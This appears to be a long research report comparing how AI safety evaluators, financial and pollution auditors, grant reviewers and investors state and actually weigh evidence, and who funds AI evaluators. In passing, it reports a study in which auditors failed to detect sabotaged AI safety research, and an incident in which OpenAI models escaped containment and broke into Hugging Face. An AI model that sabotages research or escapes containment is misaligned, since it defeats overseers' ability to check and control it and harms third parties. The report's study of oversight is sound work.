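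Holding back cases also guards against overstating the advantage of revealed weights over stated ones. When Cash and Oppenheimer tested revealed weights on the same choices used to estimate them, the weights predicted 93% of choices correctly, compared with 82% for stated weights. For choices the same people made a day or two later, the figures were 84% and 82%, so nearly all of the apparent advantage had come from fitting the weights to the original choices.

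Stated weights can predict choices better than revealed weights do. Netzer and Srinivasan's *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences* (2011) found that a careful method of asking people for their weights predicted choices of cameras and laptops better than conjoint methods did. Which weights predict better also seems to depend on the decision rule that researchers assume. In *Comparing the Efficacy of Policy-Capturing Weights and Direct Estimates for Predicting Job Choice* (2006), Slaughter, Richard and Martin measured participants' weights and, three weeks later, had them choose between imaginary job offers. Policy capturing did better when the researchers assumed that strengths could not offset weaknesses, and direct statements did better when they assumed the opposite. If an AI reviewer's stated weights predict her ratings of real files better than her revealed weights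 do, the researcher should look for a problem with the vignettes before doubting the reviewer.

### Observing reviewers while they work

Ratings show which features changed a reviewer's verdict but not the reasoning that led to it. Process tracing tries to record that reasoning step by step. Its simplest form is thinking aloud, which the four e-commerce practitioners did while they reviewed tests of a shopping assistant. Thinking aloud can reveal a criterion that the researcher had not thought to vary, so it is most useful before the vignettes are written. Policy capturing can measure only the features in its design. Aguinis and Bradley consider it a poor choice where theory does not yet identify which features to include, and AI evaluation has little such theory.

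A researcher can also log which documents the reviewer opens, in what order and for how long. This takes little effort if the developer already shares its evidence through a system that keeps such records, and it doesn't interrupt the review. If a reviewer says outside tests matter most but never opens the testers' report, the log gives reason to doubt her account. Time is a poor measure of influence, though, because she may spend an hour on an appendix that is badly written and base her decision on a sentence she read in five seconds.

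Researchers can come closer to measuring influence by asking reviewers for a probability before and after each item of evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks a safety claim is 60% likely to be true when she starts, 75% after the outside testers' report, and 80% after a description of the model's record in use. Her odds have gone from 1.5 to 3 to 4, so she has given the report a likelihood ratio of 2 and the record a ratio of 1.33. Researchers can compare these ratios, unlike regression weights, with the ones the evidence would justify under Bayes' rule, if anyone can estimate those.

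The order in which a reviewer reads the documents affects her answers. If two documents overlap, she will credit the first one she reads with what they have in common, so different reviewers should see them in different orders. Having to give a probability after every document may also make her more deliberate than usual. A comparison group that gives a probability only at the end would show whether the earlier questions changed the final verdict.

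Structured expert elicitation tests how accurate experts' probabilities are. In Cooke's method, experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions whose answers the researcher knows but they don't. The researcher scores each expert on calibration (whether things she calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time) and information (how precise her answers are), then gives more weight to experts with better scores. For AI reviewers, the calibration questions could be about the results of safety tests that a laboratory has completed but not published.

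*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes 45 experiments that compared Cooke's weights with a simple average of all the experts and with relying on the best expert alone. The experimenters judged the results with the same formula and calibration questions that had produced Cooke's weights, so success does not show that the weights work on new questions. In AI safety, the new questions are also much harder than the calibration questions. A reviewer who can predict benchmark scores may be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

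Calibration scores help a reviewer decide how to respond to a weighting gap, although they do not show how much weight she gives to outside tests or reputation. If her verdicts are well calibrated but her account of them is wrong, she should correct the account. If her verdicts are poorly calibrated, changing her stated weights would close the gap but would not improve her judgement.

### One judge's gap and disagreement between judges

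An evaluator's weighting gap is the difference between how she says she weighs evidence and how her judgments show she weighs it, so it doesn't depend on whether she agrees with other evaluators. If one evaluator says she cares only about outside tests, another says she cares only about safeguards, and both judge accordingly, they can disagree completely and neither has a gap. Two evaluators who both deny an interest in reputation but reward it can have large gaps even if they agree completely.

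Averaging across reviewers can hide gaps between their stated and revealed weights. Suppose one reviewer gives outside tests a stated weight of 40% and a revealed weight of 20%, while a colleague has a stated weight of 20% and a revealed weight of 40%. The stated and revealed weights both average 30%, so the pair appears to have no gap, although each reviewer has a gap of 20 points. Researchers should therefore calculate the gap for each person before averaging. A similar problem can arise when a panel agrees on its weights in advance. Parnell and Trainor describe a procedure in which each member of a group divides 100 points, those with the most unusual answers explain them, and everyone votes again until the group settles on one set of weights. The agreed weights may not match any member's verdicts, and comparing them with the panel's average grade would not show whose verdicts depart from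 them.

The half-sum formula can also measure disagreement between two reviewers if their revealed weights replace one reviewer's stated and revealed weights. Noise is a bigger problem in this comparison because both sets of weights are estimates. At the precision of the 32-vignette study, two reviewers with identical true weights would appear to differ by about 11 points.

*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of AI models as judges, separates noise from disagreement with a method that would also work for people. The researchers fitted weights to the verdicts of 19 judges and calculated how closely each pair's weights correlated. They then simulated verdicts in which all 19 shared the same true weights, fitted the weights again, and used the resulting correlations as the benchmark. A correlation of 0.5 between real judges shows that they weigh things differently if the simulated correlation is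 0.9, but not if it is also 0.5. *JudgeProfile* also fitted each judge's weights separately to two halves of the data to check how reproducible the weights are.

A sensible study of the auditors that AI companies are hiring this month would combine several methods. A few think-aloud sessions would identify which features to vary in the vignettes. Swing weighting would measure the auditors' stated weights, and about 32 vignettes, with five duplicates, would measure their revealed weights. Researchers would then test both sets of weights against real files. Each auditor would need perhaps half a day, and the study would be informative even with ten auditors. The table compares the methods and gives rough estimates of their costs.

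| Method | What it measures | Cost | Judges needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Order of stated weights | Minutes | One | Contains no amounts |
| Dividing 100 points | Stated weights | Minutes | One | Judges ignore the range of each criterion |
| Swing weighting | Stated weights for a given range | Up to an hour, with training | One | Judges slip back to general importance |
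| Policy capturing | Revealed weights in constructed cases | One to three hours per judge, plus writing the vignettes | One | Artificial cases; wrong decision rule |
| Conjoint analysis | Revealed weights in choices | Under half an hour for 14 choices, longer for 100 | About 200 with 14 choices; one with 100 | Short versions borrow from other judges; long ones cause fatigue |
| Regression on past decisions | Revealed weights in real verdicts | Weeks of coding, but none of the judge's time | One, with dozens of varied decisions | Features go together |
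| Thinking aloud | What the judge attends to, and in what order | About an hour per session, plus analysis | A few | Attention is not influence |
| Document logs | Which evidence the judge opens, when and for how long | Low once the software exists | One | Time is not influence |
| Probability before and after each item | How far each item moves the judge | A few minutes per item | One; several to vary the order | Order, overlap and the effect of being asked |
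| Structured elicitation | Accuracy of the judges' probabilities | Days of preparation | Several | Skill may not carry over to the real question |

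## Experiments on auditors and other expert judges

Most of the evidence on whether experts know how heavily they weigh each piece of information comes from accountants, stockbrokers and members of the public, not from AI safety evaluators. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that 25 auditors could not tell sabotaged AI safety research from honest work significantly better than chance. The study measured the auditors' accuracy, but not whether they weighed evidence as they said they did. In other fields, people's knowledge of their own weighting ranges from very good to poor, depending on how familiar the task is and how researchers ask about the weighting.

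### Financial auditors

Financial auditors, like AI safety evaluators, judge evidence that a company supplies about itself. Ashton (1974), in *Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments*, gave 63 practising auditors 32 short descriptions of a company's payroll system. Each description answered the same six yes-or-no questions about internal controls, such as whether the staff who prepared the payroll were separate from those who paid it out. The auditors rated the strength of the controls in each case, then rated them all again some weeks later. They also divided 100 points among the six questions to show how much weight they thought they had given each one.

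Auditors' stated weights closely matched the weights that Ashton inferred from their ratings by regression, with an average correlation of 0.89. The correlation between an auditor's first and second ratings was 0.81, and between different auditors' ratings it was 0.70. The questions about separation of duties accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings.

A high correlation doesn't rule out a weighting gap. Suppose an auditor gives five criteria 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 points, but her ratings imply weights of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. The correlation is 1, yet the half-sum formula gives a gap of 15 points because she has spread her points too evenly. *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reported that judges tend to make this error, overestimating how much they use minor criteria and underestimating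 how much they rely on a few major ones.

Ashton's auditors also had an advantage that AI evaluators lack, because accountants learn early in training that separation of duties is a basic control. An auditor who repeated what she had been taught would have stated roughly the weights she actually used, without any insight into her own judgement. In Nisbett and Wilson's terms, her theory of her own judgement happened to be right. AI evaluators have no common textbook, so their theories about their own verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

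*Expert Judgment in Audit Program Planning* (1976), by Edward Joyce, tested practising auditors on a less standardised task, planning how many hours to spend on different kinds of audit work. They agreed with one another much less than Ashton's auditors had, and the weights they said they used matched their plans less closely. Deciding how to investigate a company's accounts is arguably closer to what AI evaluators do than rating a payroll system from six answers.

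*Preliminary control risk assessments by computer audit specialists and non-specialists* compared how two groups of auditors judged the controls in a simple computerised system. Both groups had good insight into how they weighted the evidence. Auditors within each group also agreed closely and gave reliable ratings, but the specialists agreed with one another more than experienced non-specialists did, and their ratings were more reliable than those of inexperienced non-specialists.

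These results are hard to extend to other tasks. Bonner (1990) criticised many studies of auditors' experience for ignoring the separate steps in a judgement. An auditor must select the relevant facts, measure them, and then weight and combine them. Special knowledge may help with only some of these steps. In Ashton's descriptions, the facts were already selected and measured, so the auditors only had to weight and combine them. An evaluator with a 200-page risk report has to do all three steps, and she may describe her weights accurately but still miss the most important fact in the report.

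### Stockbrokers and the wider record

Experience may not improve experts' knowledge of how they weigh evidence, and it could worsen it. For *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* (1972), Paul Slovic, Dan Fleissner and Scott Bauman had 13 stockbrokers and a few business students judge the prospects of a set of stocks from the same financial indicators. The longer a broker had been in business, the less accurately he described how much weight he gave each indicator. This may be because experienced brokers had stopped thinking about steps that the students still took deliberately.

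With only 13 brokers, however, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The result gives researchers a reason to record AI evaluators' experience when measuring their weighting gaps, but it doesn't give companies a reason to prefer novices.

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (2008) combines results for 249 judgement tasks from 86 articles, in fields including medicine and finance. On average, people's judgements had a correlation of 0.56 with the true answers. A weighted sum of the available facts predicted their judgements with a correlation of about 0.8, so people weighed the facts fairly consistently but not perfectly.

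This meta-analysis does not compare stated weights with revealed ones, so it can't settle how much insight people have. It does show why insight is not enough, since even an evaluator with ideal weights loses accuracy if she applies them inconsistently. Suppose the best possible formula for a task would have a correlation of 0.8 with the truth. If her ratings follow those ideal weights with a correlation of only 0.8, and the rest is random, her accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

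### Whether the questions create the gap

Some studies have found that people can name what influenced them. *Who Gets What, According to Whom* (Hannan, Chen and Joseph, 2021) asked 747 American online workers to decide who should receive a public service. Depending on their group, participants allocated housing, college tuition, pain relief or life-saving treatment. Each made ten choices between two imaginary people who differed at random on eight attributes, including age, criminal history, health and occupation. Afterwards, participants rated how important each attribute had been to their decisions.

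Hannan and colleagues then ranked the attributes by how much of the variation in the choices each one explained. The correlation between this ranking and the ranking by stated importance was 0.76 among Democrats and 0.55 among Republicans, though the latter was not statistically significant. Both groups correctly said that they had paid little attention to race, political affiliation and childhood social class.

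Hannan and colleagues concluded that participants were generally good at identifying the attributes they had used, which is reasonable for the groups as a whole. They also concluded that Democrats were better at it than Republicans, but the evidence for this is weak. Each correlation rests on only eight attributes, so a difference between 0.76 and 0.55 could easily arise by chance. The sample also contained almost twice as many Democrats, so their averages were less noisy.

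Health was the main exception. Participants said they had relied on it heavily, especially for life-saving treatment, but it explained little of the variation in their choices. They may have misjudged how much they relied on it, or they may have used it in opposite ways. If half of them favoured patients with a chronic illness and half favoured healthy ones, the effects could have cancelled out in the group even if each person relied heavily on health. Only an analysis of each person's choices could separate these explanations, and ten choices per person are too few for that.

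Other researchers have argued that people know more about their weights than they can express in numbers, for example by dividing 100 points among the factors. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Policies*, asked students to pick out their own revealed weights from a display that also contained other people's. Many could, even though the weights they had stated unaided were often a poor match.

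Cash and Oppenheimer showed in simulations that noise in the revealed weights also exaggerates the gap. An AI evaluator who does badly on a points exercise should therefore get a second test before anyone concludes that she doesn't understand her own verdicts. Researchers could show her five sets of weights, one of them inferred from her own ratings, and ask which is hers.

### What people reward in AI responses

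The largest recent comparison of stated and revealed weights concerns AI systems, though the judges were members of the public rating chatbots. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them in an AI response, from 0 to 100. They then held about six conversations each. Each one began with a prompt that went to as many as four models, and the participant scored their answers on a scale of 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people, seven attributes and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

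Participants strongly favored longer answers, though the survey had not asked about length. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating about 5.6 points higher, after controlling for other features and for which model produced the answer. Relevance to the prompt was associated with an increase of 3.7 points, lists and headings with an increase of 1.9, and language that refused a request or disclaimed ability with a decrease of 2.1. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

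Cautious phrases were a bad measure of safety, because answers with more of them did not seem safer to the participants. The results therefore don't show that people say they want safety and then ignore it. Most of the other text measures also matched participants' judgments poorly. For example, the number of names and figures in an answer was meant to measure how factual and informative it was, but was only weakly related to how factual participants found it.

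The apparent agreement between participants' stated priorities and their ratings depended on how Chen and colleagues measured each attribute. They estimated how much more a participant rewarded an attribute when she had said it mattered more to her. With the text measures, the average effect was 0.09 rating points, which was not clearly different from zero. They then measured each attribute by how well other participants thought the model performed on it. When one analysis included both measures, the effect was 0.85 points for these perceptions and 0.00 for the text measures.

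People who said they valued factuality, for instance, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found factual. This match was specific to the attribute, since the average effect fell to about zero when the researchers paired each priority with other people's perceptions of a *different* attribute. But the effect of 0.85 points is small on a 100-point scale, and models that seemed good on one attribute usually seemed good on all of them. The perceptions also described each model as a whole, not the particular answer a participant was rating.

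A study of AI evaluators could easily make the same mistake. An evaluator who says that outside tests matter most to her may be thinking of how rigorous the tests seem. If researchers record only how many days the tests took, her ratings may hardly depend on that number, and she will appear to have a large weighting gap. Researchers should ask a second group of evaluators how rigorous each set of tests seems, and check whether her ratings match those answers more closely than they match the number of days.

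Participants' specific requests helped to predict how much weight they gave to answer length, but their relative priorities among the seven broad attributes did not. After each conversation, participants could write open feedback, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. The software that identified these requests missed most of the indirect ones, so the true relationship is uncertain. Still, the finding suggests that a developer will probably learn more by asking an evaluator whether a third week of testing would change her mind than by asking how much she values rigour.

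Chen and colleagues could say much less about individual participants. In their statistical model, people appeared to differ in stable ways, especially in how much they rewarded length. But when the researchers split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated weights from each, the two sets of weights had an average correlation of only 0.021. Someone who seemed to strongly favor long answers in one half was barely more likely than anyone else to seem to do so in the other.

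The poor match between the halves does not prove that people were erratic, because six conversations with three or four answers each contain too little information to tell. When the researchers simulated participants whose weights differed by the amounts they had estimated, the correlations between halves were still no more than 0.044. By the standard formula for the reliability of a longer test, raising 0.044 to an acceptable 0.8 would take roughly 250 conversations per person.

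The reasons participants gave for their choices were far steadier, with split-half correlations of 0.55 to 0.76. A person can therefore give the same explanation repeatedly even when there is too little data to check it. Outsiders are in a similar position with METR, which has published few reviews. Such a check would need far fewer cases with designed vignettes than with ordinary conversations.

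### Scientific peer review

Grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) are perhaps the closest large-scale parallel to AI safety reviewers. They are outside experts who read a long technical argument by someone who wants their approval, score it on several criteria and then give an overall score. For many years the criteria were the significance of the research, the investigators, innovation, the approach (the methods) and the research environment. NIH told reviewers that the overall score should not be an average of the criterion scores and let them decide how much weight to give each criterion.

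In *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes for National Institutes of Health Peer-Reviewed Applications*, Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) examined more than 123,700 applications. The score for approach best predicted both the overall score and the chance of funding, followed at some distance by the score for significance. An applicant who read only the official list of criteria might have given all five equal attention.

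Nobody varied the criteria one at a time, so these are not revealed weights in the strict sense. The same reviewers gave all the scores, so a reviewer who disliked a proposal may have marked down its methods to justify a verdict she had already reached. Almost every serious applicant works at a well-equipped institution, so the environment score could matter greatly to reviewers and still explain little of the variation in overall scores. NIH did not ask reviewers to state their weights, so the study can't show whether the result would have surprised them.

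NIH changed how it reviews grant applications due from late January 2025, partly to reduce the influence of reputation. Reviewers now give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. They no longer score the investigators and the environment, and only judge whether the expertise and resources are sufficient for the project. This makes reputation a minimum requirement instead of something that can offset weak methods. AI rating panels could treat a developer's reputation the same way, although reviewers who know the developer's name may still let its reputation affect their overall grade.

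### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An evaluator who knows exactly how much weight she gives each piece of evidence may still have a reason to misreport her findings. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting industrial plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that changed how these auditors got work and how they were paid.

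Under the old system, auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the regulator seldom checked the work. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

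The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 of them entered the new system and the rest stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
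- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's readings, with a 20% chance of a visit.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the agency.

The 20% chance is more of a deterrent than it may seem. If the visits were independent, an auditor who invented readings at ten plants would have had about an 89% chance that the agency checked at least one of them.

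To check audits done under the old system, the researchers sent the same agencies to a sample of the plants that had stayed in it. They found that 29% of these audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and their readings were higher on average, by at least half of the original understatement.

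Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the plant could neither choose nor pay them. Their training and instruments were the same under both systems, so better auditors did not account for the improvement.

More reliable reports also led plants to pollute less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

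The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant got all of them. Auditors may have become more honest because plants could no longer replace them, because the agency might catch them, or because the better pay gave them more to lose. The researchers found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the accuracy bonus itself helped.

This gap between statement and behaviour differs from the one in Ashton's study, because an auditor who writes down a reading he never took knows he is misreporting. Asking him to reflect on how he weighs evidence would not help, but changing who pays him might. An AI evaluator could have either problem, and the two need different remedies.

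Pollution is also much easier to check than the safety of an AI system. Two agencies that measure the same chimney within a few weeks should get similar results, so a large discrepancy is evidence of a bad audit, but competent AI evaluators can disagree in good faith about whether a risk is low. The Gujarat system could work for the factual parts of a safety review, such as whether a test took place, how a model scored or whether a monitoring system was running. Paying evaluators for the accuracy of their overall verdicts would be much harder.

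### Who pays AI evaluators

AI evaluation in 2026 has some features of both Gujarat systems. Developers choose their evaluators and control what the evaluators see, but some evaluators refuse developers' money. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

Anthropic has brought in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work directly, citing urgency, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. The nonprofit evaluators it was negotiating with in October planned to use their own funds.

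METR takes no payment from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months of 2026. CNBC compares this with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, though the commitments may cover several years of work. METR didn't charge OpenAI for helping to investigate how the company's models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

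METR's refusal of payment removes the incentive that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat, but METR still depends on developers for access to their models. Barnes, METR's founder, lists this free access among its conflicting incentives and writes that METR is "definitely not immune" from them. A developer that disliked a review could give METR less access next time.

Donors can also have influence. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that the nonprofit, which tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, received $22.7 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. A foundation has no model to sell, so it has less reason than a developer to want a favourable verdict, but it may still affect which risks an evaluator studies.

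For-profit evaluators may lose business if they criticise the companies that pay them. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do tasks in particular industries, raised $40 million in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, according to CNBC. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC what would happen to an auditor who published an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, fears that evaluators who rely on the big laboratories for revenue will start approving whatever they are shown.

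The table compares the two systems in Gujarat with the arrangements at the leading AI companies.

| Feature | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | AI companies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Anthropic pays Accenture; donors pay METR |
| Repeat checks by others | Few | 20% chance, unannounced | The White House accord requires none |
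| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year | The accord provides none |
| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The company's board committee, under the accord |

Nobody has measured whether AI evaluators reach more favourable verdicts when the developer pays them. The Gujarat results make this a reasonable suspicion, but the environmental auditors there sold a cheap, standard report and competed fiercely on price. AI evaluators are few and prominent, and one caught approving a dangerous model would lose the reputation that makes its approval valuable. This risk to their reputation should restrain them more than it restrained the Gujarat auditors, whose reports hardly anyone read.

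### Access as a form of payment

Access may be the most valuable thing a developer can offer an evaluator that takes no money. OpenAI has let outside testers in cybersecurity and biology use models both with and without safeguards, and has let several organisations read models' written reasoning. An evaluator can't do good work without such access, and each developer decides who gets it. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and the companies they assess as a "lopsided power dynamic".

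A dispute at OpenAI in October shows that outside evaluators' access to information can depend on employees as well as on contracts. The company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said work with external assessors was a core part of its safety efforts. Whichever account is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less, and the evaluators may not notice what is missing.

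Developers also influence what the public learns. For a report on the risk that AI agents cause harm inside AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish. The companies had no editorial control over METR's conclusions, but readers may not be able to check those conclusions because a company can withhold the evidence that would hurt it most.

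Technical methods can solve part of the problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. AVERI sent encrypted prompts into a secure computing environment at Google, and AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. Google could not see the questions, so it could not train the model on them, just as a plant in Gujarat could not prepare for an unannounced visit. AVERI could not see the model weights. It gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

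### Proposals to separate evaluators from developers

A common fund would most closely resemble the central pool in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at the time came to $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

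The plan covers the choice of auditor and the source of payment, but not the repeat checks or the bonus for accuracy. In Gujarat, the old system already required rotation, which had not prevented false reports. Repeat checks could be affordable. If a repeat cost as much as the original, having a second team repeat one in five basic AI audits would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per audit at Brundage and colleagues' estimated prices.

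Lawmakers are creating a different kind of separation. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a bill setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, contains similar provisions. A government that licenses such organisations could presumably withdraw the licence of one that approved everything. Gujarat's regulator could also decertify dishonest auditors, but it rarely checked their readings, so the threat had little effect until the experiment added unannounced visits.

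## Investors and insurers: stated safety criteria and where the money goes

Investors and insurers can lose their own money if an AI developer's safety claim is false, so they have good reason to weigh the evidence carefully. However, no published study seems to examine how investors weigh these claims. Funding rounds, share prices and shareholder votes do not show how they do it, because each reflects many things besides safety. Experiments on venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, suggest that investors' own accounts would not show it either.

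### What investors say they ask for

*The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024), by the Australian fund manager Alphinity and Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, is one of the more detailed guides for investors. Investors following it first work out how much AI could matter to a company, drawing on 27 examples of AI use across nine sectors. They then check ten indicators of how the company governs AI, such as whether its board is accountable for AI and whether it has a public AI policy. If the answers worry them, they can examine the company more closely against a set of ethical principles.

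CSIRO describes the toolkit as adaptable, so investors decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. Alphinity and CSIRO interviewed 28 listed companies for the project, and CSIRO reports that few companies disclosed their AI policies, so investors may also struggle to fill in the toolkit.

The toolkit covers companies that use AI in any industry, including banks and retailers. It is less suited to judging the developer of a frontier model. A developer could have an accountable board and a good published policy and still have weak evidence that its newest model can't help someone attack a power grid.

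Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, set out its expectations in 2023 in *Responsible artificial intelligence*. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho asked boards to take responsibility for AI, and companies to manage its risks and be open about how they use it. They listed regulatory, operational and reputational risks to companies, and said AI could also harm society at large. In its latest report on responsible investment, Norges Bank Investment Management (2026) gives a financial reason to care about these risks, which is that companies that manage risk well are better placed to create value in the long run.

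### Whose losses count

A safety reviewer asks how likely a model is to cause serious harm to anyone, while an investor asks how much that risk reduces the value of her shares. Harm to other people affects that value only if it costs the company money, through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

Suppose releasing a model would earn a developer $2 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage to others. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a reviewer who counts everyone's losses equally would oppose the release. If the developer is worth $100 billion, though, its shareholders can't lose more than that, because the law does not make them pay the company's debts. Even if a court orders the company to pay for all the damage, their expected loss is at most $1 billion, so the release is still worth at least $1 billion to them.

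The same difference affects how much a safeguard is worth. A safeguard that halves the chance of disaster saves society $2.5 billion on average but shareholders at most $500 million. If it costs $1 billion, the reviewer would want it and the shareholders would not. An investor who gives safeguards much less weight than a reviewer does may therefore be judging their value to shareholders correctly. She has a weighting gap only if she says that safeguards matter more to her than they do.

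Investors can also react more strongly than a reviewer would, because an incident that does little harm, such as a chatbot insulting a celebrity, may still lose the developer an important customer.

Large diversified funds are a partial exception, because they own shares in many of the companies that a disaster would damage. Suppose a fund owns 1.5% of every listed company, and $300 billion of the $500 billion in damage would fall on listed companies other than the developer. The fund would gain 1.5% of $2 billion, or $30 million, from the release, but its expected loss on the other companies would be 1.5% of $3 billion, or $45 million. It would therefore be better off without the release, even if the developer paid no compensation. But the fund would still not bear any of the other $200 billion in damage, which would fall on people and on organisations in which it owns no shares.

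### How shareholders vote

Shareholders in a listed company can put requests to a vote at its annual meeting. In 2026 the number of proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double figures for the first time, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. Average support for these proposals fell to 7.6%, from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024. An AI proposal at IBM got 2.4%, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026).

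The published figures understate support among ordinary investors at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders hold special shares with ten votes each. The founders control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. Dividing the published support by the share of votes the founders don't control gives the support among everyone else, assuming the founders voted against every AI proposal and all other shareholders voted.

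| Proposal | Company | Published support | Estimated support without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on risks from how the company obtains data for AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Same | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Report on data centres, AI and climate targets | Amazon | 18.4% | 18% (no special shares) |
| Similar | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| Similar | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |
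| Create an AI advisory council focused on workers | Amazon | 0.001% | 0.001% (no special shares) |

Published support for climate targets was more than twice as high at Amazon as at the other two companies, but estimated support among ordinary investors was almost equal at all three. Nearly all of the apparent difference came from who held the votes. The proposal with the most support among ordinary investors was about data, and none of the proposals in the table addressed whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

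Glass Lewis concludes that investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. This is plausible, and it makes the votes weak evidence of what investors think about AI safety. A shareholder who opposed the Alphabet committee proposal may have thought that AI was safe, or that it was dangerous but the audit committee was too busy to oversee it.

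Many investors also follow professional advice. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that support for proposals differed sharply depending on what ISS, another voting adviser, had recommended. ISS may recommend proposals that investors would support anyway. But if investors do follow its recommendations, the votes partly reflect how ISS weighs AI risk.

Shareholders also don't get to vote on every proposal. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, effectively stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, four of which still reached a vote, and seven in 2026, none of which did. Average support could therefore change because the mix of proposals on the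 ballot changed, even if no investor changed her mind.

### What venture capitalists say and what they do

*How do venture capitalists make decisions?* surveyed 889 venture capitalists at 681 firms, who said the management team mattered more to them than the product or technology. An older review, Khanin (2006), in *Venture Capitalists' Investment and Reinvestment Decisions*, lists the criteria that 27 studies identified. Management came first in 13 of the studies.

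Khanin sorts the criteria into eleven groups, including the market, the product, competition and the expected return. None of them is harm to outsiders. The group called "risk" covers dangers to the investment, such as competition or difficulty in selling the shares. The studies are too old to include today's AI companies, whose investors may well think about safety more. Still, they suggest that safety would normally affect a venture capitalist's decision through another criterion, such as whether the developer's managers seem competent.

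Most of these studies relied on what investors said about their own decisions. In *A Lack of Insight*, Zacharakis and Meyer (1998) tested whether such accounts are accurate. They used policy capturing to infer how venture capitalists weighed the facts in a series of investment decisions, then asked the investors what weights they thought they had used. This was probably the experiment Zacharakis reported in 1995, which Khanin lists as having 51 participants in three groups.

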